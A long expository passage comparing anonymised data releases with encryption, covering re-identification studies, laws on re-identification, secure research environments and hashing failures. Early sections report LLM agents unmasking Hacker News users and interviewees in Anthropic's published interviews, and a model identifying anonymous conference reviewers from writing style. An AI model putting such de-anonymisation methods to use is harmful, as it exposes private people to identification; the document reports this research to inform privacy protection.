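Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Each person in the table also had a match among the candidates, which an attacker could not count on. When they assumed that only one person in 10,000 had a match, they estimated that the system would still find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. They argue that the models mostly do what a skilled investigator could do, at a much lower price. An agent that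 searched the web by itself correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

Researchers have also attacked a real release several times. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Tianshi Li soon identified six of 24 scientists who had described particular projects. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 with fair confidence. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found 53 identifiable interviews in the whole set, including some where the attack only narrowed the speaker down to a few people, such as one paper's co-authors. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

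Nobody outside Anthropic can check how many identifications researchers missed, so Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. Hiding the names of people and organisations did not help much. In a sample of interviews that a model could identify before the names were hidden, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3%. When Wen and Li replaced revealing details with plausible false ones, average accuracy halved, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

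A model may not need to search the web to identify an anonymous writer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Iyyer gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews that experts had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Without web access, the model correctly identified who wrote 55% of them. It did better with people whose writing had appeared more often in its training data. A reviewer in 2020 could therefore have left out every personal detail and still become identifiable later by publishing more papers.

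If data holders cannot recall the files, AI companies may not be able to block the attacks either. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Wen and Li also found that two of the five strongest set-ups used models that anyone can download and run, so no company can watch for misuse.

### Encrypted messages can wait too

Encryption has a similar weakness. Someone can record an encrypted message today and keep it until the cipher fails. During the 1940s, the US recorded Soviet telegrams it could not read. Soviet clerks had used some of their one-time pads twice, and American codebreakers exploited this mistake to read parts of about 3,000 messages over the following decades. The Soviet Union could not take the telegrams back. Anyone who recorded DES-encrypted bank messages in 1990 can read them now.

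The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. Some secrets will come out too early if x + y > z, where x is the number of years a secret must last, y is the number of years users need to change ciphers, and z is the number of years until attackers can break the old cipher. If an attacker has already recorded a message, y no longer matters, and the secret will come out too early if x > z. The same test applies to a published file.

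People have more control over z in encryption than in anonymisation. Using a 256-bit AES key takes little more computation than using a 128-bit one, and even a quantum computer using the best general search method would need about 2^128 steps to find it. A sender can therefore make z very large, at least for the AES part of the message, without making the message less useful to the recipient. To delay an attack on a medical file, a hospital must remove details that researchers want, and it cannot estimate z without guessing what will appear online. z also varies from patient to patient, and a governor's record may be identifiable on the day of release.

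An attacker must also intercept an encrypted message and pay to store it, whereas anyone can get a published file by asking for it. The owner of encrypted files can destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. A public data release has no key to destroy, because readers need to be able to use it.

Public-key encryption is the kind of encryption most like a data release. If an attacker breaks the method that two people used to agree on an AES key, the strength of AES does not protect their messages. The unnamed weaknesses that the US government and AI companies announced in December 2026 may therefore expose old messages that migrating to a new method cannot protect. Differential privacy makes a data release more like a well-encrypted message, because its guarantee does not weaken over time. But a data holder that chooses too large an ε cannot lower it after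 the release.

### Lending data instead of publishing them

A data holder that keeps control of the copies can still reverse a release. Narayanan and colleagues want those who release de-identified data to the whole public to bear the burden of proof. Otherwise, they recommend limiting a release to the narrowest audience that can deliver the intended benefit. The simplest way to do this is with a contract. According to Narayanan in 2011, the US agency that supplied the hospital database required buyers to take an online course, describe their research and sign a promise not to identify anyone. Access to California's data cost only $35.

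A contract lets the holder demand that users delete their copies, but the holder cannot check that they have done so. Heritage's contestants also had to accept terms that banned identifying patients. El Emam and Arbuckle think the terms would work against the most likely attackers, acquaintances living in the US or Canada, but El Emam's own paper acknowledges that enforcing them worldwide would be difficult. Contracts work better with a few hundred users whom the holder knows and has vetted than with thousands of strangers who click "I agree".

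Secure research environments go further by keeping the records in one place. A researcher logs in to the holder's computers or sends a program to run there, and receives only results. OpenSAFELY, built in 2020 by a team led from Oxford University, works this way with English family doctors' patient records. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, the system runs them on the real records, and staff check the tables before releasing them. If someone finds a weakness, the operators can change the rules for everybody the same day.

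This is the closest data release comes to a replaceable cipher, but it has substantial drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the computers and for staff to vet projects and check results. Researchers wait for approval, cannot always use the software they want, and may find it difficult to try out ideas on records they are not allowed to see. People without a university post may not get access at all. The central store is also an attractive target for hackers. Released results are as permanent as any other publication, and enough accurate totals would still allow a reconstruction attack.

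Staged release is meant to keep some of the benefits of openness. For contests like Heritage's, Narayanan suggested giving everyone a small part of the data, or an artificial version, and letting the best contestants run their programs on the rest without downloading it. This would have exposed fewer patients, though artificial data can leak too. It would also have kept most contestants away from the full records, and Heritage had wanted as many people as possible to try. A holder that starts with a small group can stop if someone finds a fault, but a successful first year is weak evidence that the data will withstand side information that appears in the tenth.

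Stages can also last much longer. The US government publishes the original census forms, with names, 72 years after each count. By then many of the people on them have died, and the answers can do less harm to those still alive. However, historians will have to wait until 2092 to read the forms from 2020.

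## Who looks for breaks in anonymised data, and who acts on them?

Releasing anonymised data in stages helps only if somebody finds a weakness while few people have the file. In the AES contest, rival teams looked for weaknesses in each other's ciphers, and NIST was ready to drop any cipher they broke. A hospital that publishes patient records has no rival teams trying to break its anonymisation. Anyone who does break it has usually learned something private about a stranger, and may have good reason not to tell anyone.

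### Testing on real people

A cryptographer can attack a cipher using random text, which exposes nobody, and prove success by producing the key. An attack on medical records is convincing only if the patients are real, because invented patients have no newspaper stories or online profiles to match to the records. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, do not count an attack as successful until someone has verified the match, which may mean contacting the patient or asking the patient's family, colleagues or neighbours. An ethics board may forbid this, as Cohen's did with the edX students, so researchers who follow the rules can end up with weaker evidence than those who don't.

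One partial solution is for researchers to search for their own records. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how Vanessa Teague looked for hers in a file of Australian medical bills. The file included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None had given birth on the same dates, so Teague was not in the file, but she would have been easy to find if she had been.

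A data holder can also hire an attacker. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes an outside team that tried to identify the 500 American participants in a drug trial. The team gave the trial's sponsor only summary results, so the sponsor never learned whom the team had identified. This arrangement protects the patients well, but it happens only when a data holder chooses to pay for it, and other researchers cannot easily check the result.

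### Why successes stay quiet

Researchers have little reason to report routine successes because, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, the first use of a new attack may lead to a publication but later uses rarely do. In 2001 a group of undergraduates working on a class project identified 35% of the victims in a file of Chicago murders by comparing it with a public register of deaths.

The lack of published attacks matters more for data than for ciphers. Everyone who uses AES uses the same algorithm, so one published break would warn them all. Data releases differ, so an attack on one hospital's records does not show whether another's are safe. A particular file may have no announced break only because nobody has tried to break it.

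People who attack data for gain have even less reason to disclose their attacks. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. Ross Anderson writes in *Inference Control*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that some British research data, including data on people with HIV, were deliberately re-identified after patients had been promised anonymity.

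In his 2024 talk *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization*, Desfontaines said he had heard of an American start-up that reconstructed census records, put names to them and linked them with medical information to target advertisements for health insurance. He also said that people commonly rebuild census records for political targeting, and quoted a demographer who called doing so "a pain in the neck" but possible. These claims are testimony, and the start-up story is second-hand and names no company. Desfontaines also worked for Tumult, which sells differential privacy software. But advertisers have a motive for such attacks, and nobody involved would gain by publicising them.

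Desfontaines concedes that there are few, if any, known cases of criminals attacking anonymised data. Criminals may not need to if they can steal records with names on them. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, cite 725 breaches of American health data in 2023, involving more than 133 million records.

### Fourteen attacks

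The 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues is the best-known attempt to count the published attacks. They screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 that described actual re-identifications. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, and six of the 14 were on health data. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, or 34% in health data. Many of the files were tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for health data ran from 0 to 74%.

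In 12 of the 14 cases, the data holder had followed no recognised standard for de-identification. Netflix, for instance, had left exact dates in its file. One exception was a sample of UK census records whose risks statisticians had assessed in detail. The other was a set of 15,000 American patient records that met the federal health privacy rule, HIPAA. A team commissioned by the US health department correctly identified two of those patients, or 0.013%.

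That figure supports the defenders of de-identification, but it comes from a single experiment that used the side information available around 2010. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge whether de-identification works. They also warned that unpublished attacks could change the average in either direction. Researchers may not publish failures, and people who profit from successes may hide them. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks, each identifying 10% of records, would be enough to lower the average significantly.

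People who cite the review often leave out this caution. *Global healthcare fairness*, which argues for sharing more health data, cites it as evidence that attacks rarely succeed on data that meet modern standards. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* repeats the 0.013%, though it also notes that there have been few attacks. The review's original statement of interests disclosed that all four co-authors did consulting work on de-identification, but not that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. El Emam and colleagues (2015) added this in a correction. The omission does not affect the count, which anyone can repeat.

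Attacks became more common after the review. Behre and colleagues cite a count of 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016. But when they searched the literature up to November 2024 for attacks on patient data, they found so few that they had to include other kinds of data.

Cohen chose the edX file partly to answer the review, because experts had prepared the file under legal supervision. He says it arguably met HIPAA's alternative standard, which requires a qualified expert to judge the risk to be "very small" and document the reasons. The edX team had called its risk "low". Cohen also objects to the argument that attacks by privacy researchers prove little because ordinary people lack the skill. Culnane and colleagues say an undergraduate in computing could have carried out their attack.

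Three probable matches do not show that most people in a well-prepared file are at risk, but a later study gives more reason for concern. In 2017 Sweeney and colleagues examined records from an environmental health study of 50 Californian homes, after reducing them to the detail that HIPAA allows. According to Anderson, they could identify 25% of the participants by name. When they replaced birth years with ten-year ranges, the figure fell to 3%, but they could still identify 18% by address, partly because the records described the type of housing. The study was very small, but its success rate was far above 0.013%.

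### A crime to look

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published about 3 billion medical and pharmacy claims online. They covered a tenth of the people in the national health insurance system, and some dated back to 1984. The department removed names, shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks and replaced doctors' numbers with codes.

The department also published how it made the codes. A program used each doctor's real number as the starting point for generating a "random" one. A computer's random numbers are determined by the starting point, so anyone who guessed which program the department had used could work backwards to the real numbers. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague did so and reported it on 8 September. The department took the file down the same day, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. Giving each doctor a randomly chosen number would have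 avoided the problem.

Up to this point the system worked much as it does for ciphers, with outsiders reporting a fault privately and the data holder acting at once. But three weeks later the attorney-general, George Brandis, said the government would make it a crime to re-identify data it had published, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The law would apply from the day after the announcement, even though Parliament had not yet seen it. His office said at first that legitimate research could continue, but the bill contained no general exemption for research.

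The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, from the Senate inquiry into the bill, sets out the arguments. Brandis replied that most universities were state bodies and so fell outside the law, and that the minister could exempt others. Parliament could not have vetoed the minister's decisions. Researchers at private companies, or at the federally run Australian National University, would have needed an exemption. The bill also could not have stopped people abroad, who could have downloaded the file just as easily.

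According to Computerworld's *Government hasn't given up on 're-identification' bill*, the Melbourne team warned that researchers might be afraid to tell the government what they had found. The privacy commissioner, Timothy Pilgrim, said the government should protect its data properly before making criminals of researchers, according to iTnews' *OAIC tells govt to fix its privacy before criminalising data re-identification*. Opposition senators objected that agencies would face no criminal penalty for publishing badly protected data. The bill never passed. In 2023 the government instead agreed to a proposal to punish re-identification intended to harm someone, according to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*.

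In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. Someone testing the protection has a defence if they meant no harm, reasonably believed the test was in the public interest, and told the regulator or the data holder promptly, within 72 hours where feasible. The accused has to prove all this, but researchers know the conditions beforehand and can plan to meet them. California's 2020 law is narrower. It bans re-identifying patient data, and its exception for testers covers only those hired by the data holder, so it does not protect someone who finds a fault uninvited.

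Contracts can also stop researchers from looking for breaks. El Emam and colleagues recommend agreements that forbid researchers to re-identify anyone and hold them accountable if they do. A researcher who has signed one cannot test the data without breaching it, so the data holder loses its most likely source of warnings.

### Legal threats to cryptographers

Cryptographers have also faced legal obstacles. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel J. Bernstein, then a student, sued for the right to publish a cipher he had designed. A judge ruled in 1996 that program code was protected speech, and the government relaxed most of its controls in 2000. EFF printed the design of its DES-breaking machine in a book partly because the controls covered electronic copies but not paper ones.

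In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove the hidden marks it planned to put in recordings. Edward Felten, who later wrote with Narayanan about data privacy, took part with a team. The team believed it had succeeded and turned down the chance of a prize, which would have required silence. In April 2001 the record companies' association warned that publishing the results could lead to legal action under a 1998 US copyright law that restricts tools for getting round copy protection. Felten withdrew a conference paper and sued for the right to present it. The association then said it had never intended to sue, and he presented the paper that August.

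These rules protected record companies' products and the government's ability to read foreign messages. Laws on re-identification protect patients, whom a researcher can harm by publishing their names. Some restriction on research is therefore easier to justify for anonymised data than for ciphers. But the Australian bill would have punished identifying people whatever the researcher intended, and agencies learn about faults in their anonymisation from researchers who identify people.

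### What the law counts as anonymous

Whether anyone acts on a break depends partly on whether the law recognises it as one. Culnane and colleagues went on to search the Australian file for 43 well-known patients, using childbirths, sports injuries and surgery mentioned on Wikipedia or in news stories. Seven searches each matched exactly one record. Since the file covered a tenth of the population, one would expect it to include only about four of the 43 people, so some matches may have been coincidences. The team used national billing totals to check that some of the matches were unique in the country.

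They also found more than 55,000 mothers who were unique in the file by year of birth and the dates they had children, even after allowing for the shifted dates. Shifting dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 unique, and would have ruined many studies of pregnancy.

The regulator's report, *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018), found that the department had illegally disclosed doctors' personal information, but not patients'. Australian law protects people who are "reasonably identifiable". The commissioner considered the risk to any given patient extremely low, because an attacker would need to know about the patient's unusual features or much of their medical history, and could hardly confirm a match in a 10% sample. That may be true of an average patient, but a politician whose operation was in the news would be at greater risk. The commissioner also found that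 the department's precautions had been inadequate for such sensitive data, and doubted whether anyone could safely publish a file this detailed and keep it useful.

In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the same researchers blame the federal government's refusal to deal with the patients' exposure for a similar mistake in the state of Victoria, which had released records of more than a billion journeys on 15 million public transport cards. According to Anderson, most people could find their own card from one or two journeys and identify someone who had travelled with them. The researchers also found cards used by members of parliament and checked their guesses against the politicians' tweets.

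The legal test matters because passing it removes nearly all other obligations. According to *Anonymization*, an organisation can usually keep anonymous data indefinitely, use them for any purpose and share them with anyone, without asking the people concerned. A data holder therefore has a strong incentive to use the cheapest method that passes.

HIPAA offers the simplest test. A hospital can comply by removing 18 kinds of detail, including names, telephone numbers, all parts of dates except the year, and most places smaller than a state, as long as it does not know of a way to identify someone from what remains. A clerk can check these removals without statistics. But the list does not limit how many diagnoses, treatments or household details stay in a record, and it dates from around 2000, before most patients had social media accounts. A file can therefore satisfy the list even if an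 attacker could easily match the remaining details to a person.

EU law has a more flexible test. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities advised organisations to check whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something about them. The authorities said k-anonymity prevents singling out, which Cohen and Nissim later disputed with their attacks. The authorities gave differential privacy only a qualified endorsement.

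The word "reasonably" lets judges consider who is likely to attack. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that identification is not reasonably likely if the law forbids it or if it takes disproportionate effort. A legal ban can therefore help make a file anonymous without any change to the data. In September 2025 the court ruled on coded comments that an EU banking agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. It held that coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that cannot reasonably reverse the coding. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change.

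The UK regulator's guidance of March 2025 asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who can use the internet, libraries and public records but is not usually a skilled hacker. Around 2000, British courts accepted that well-protected statistics about prescriptions could fall outside privacy rules. Anderson, who evaluated the system that produced them, says it protected doctors well at first. But by 2015 a competing system used different protections on the same kind of data, and a drug company with access to both could occasionally work out what a doctor had prescribed.

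These tests have sensible aims, since hospitals could share hardly any data if lawyers treated every conceivable attack as a break. But a court has to guess who will attack the data, while cryptographers avoid guessing by assuming a powerful attacker. The answer can also change after the data is released. With an AI agent of the kind Lermen and colleagues tested, a competent intruder in 2026 can do work that would have taken a skilled investigator hours in 2016.

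The GDPR test allows for new technology, but that helps only if someone repeats the test. Australia may require this. *Privacy Reform*, an August 2026 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, describes a draft bill that would require organisations to check regularly whether de-identified information remains de-identified. This would be an improvement, but only for data that an organisation still holds.

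### Hashed taxi numbers and old hash functions

New York's taxi file failed because of a mistake that experts had warned about for years. The city disguised the cab and driver numbers with MD5, a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random. Hashing is a poor disguise for short numbers because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results. Narayanan and colleagues list warnings about this from 2008, 2011 and 2012, the last by Felten, then at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. New York released its file in 2014, and the Australian department made a similar mistake two years later.

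MD5 was also a broken hash function by then, but for a different reason. Software uses hash functions to check that a file or a website's certificate is genuine, so finding two inputs with the same output, called a collision, must be impractical. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions in a central part of MD5, and cryptographers began advising people to switch to a stronger function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the full MD5 in 2004. Many companies went on using it until 2008, when researchers used a collision to create a fake certificate authority that web browsers would trust. In 2012 analysts found that the spyware Flame had used another collision to pass as Microsoft software. These collisions made no difference to the taxi file, because a newer hash function would have exposed the drivers just as easily.

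SHA-1 took almost as long to retire, from the attack by Wang's team in 2005 until browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates in 2017. In between, NIST told US agencies to stop using it for most digital signatures by the end of 2013, and the rules for certificate issuers banned new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016. NIST plans to end the last approved uses of SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

Twelve years is a poor record, and users of encryption ignored good advice much as New York did. But browser makers could eventually force the change. Once they refused SHA-1 certificates, website owners had to replace them or lose visitors. New York's regulator faced no such pressure before it released the file. Afterwards, it left out cab and driver numbers and, from 2016, gave zones instead of exact locations. Other organisations have been slower to learn. Desfontaines said in 2024 that regulators still had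 to tell people that hashing is not anonymisation, and the FTC published another reminder that July.
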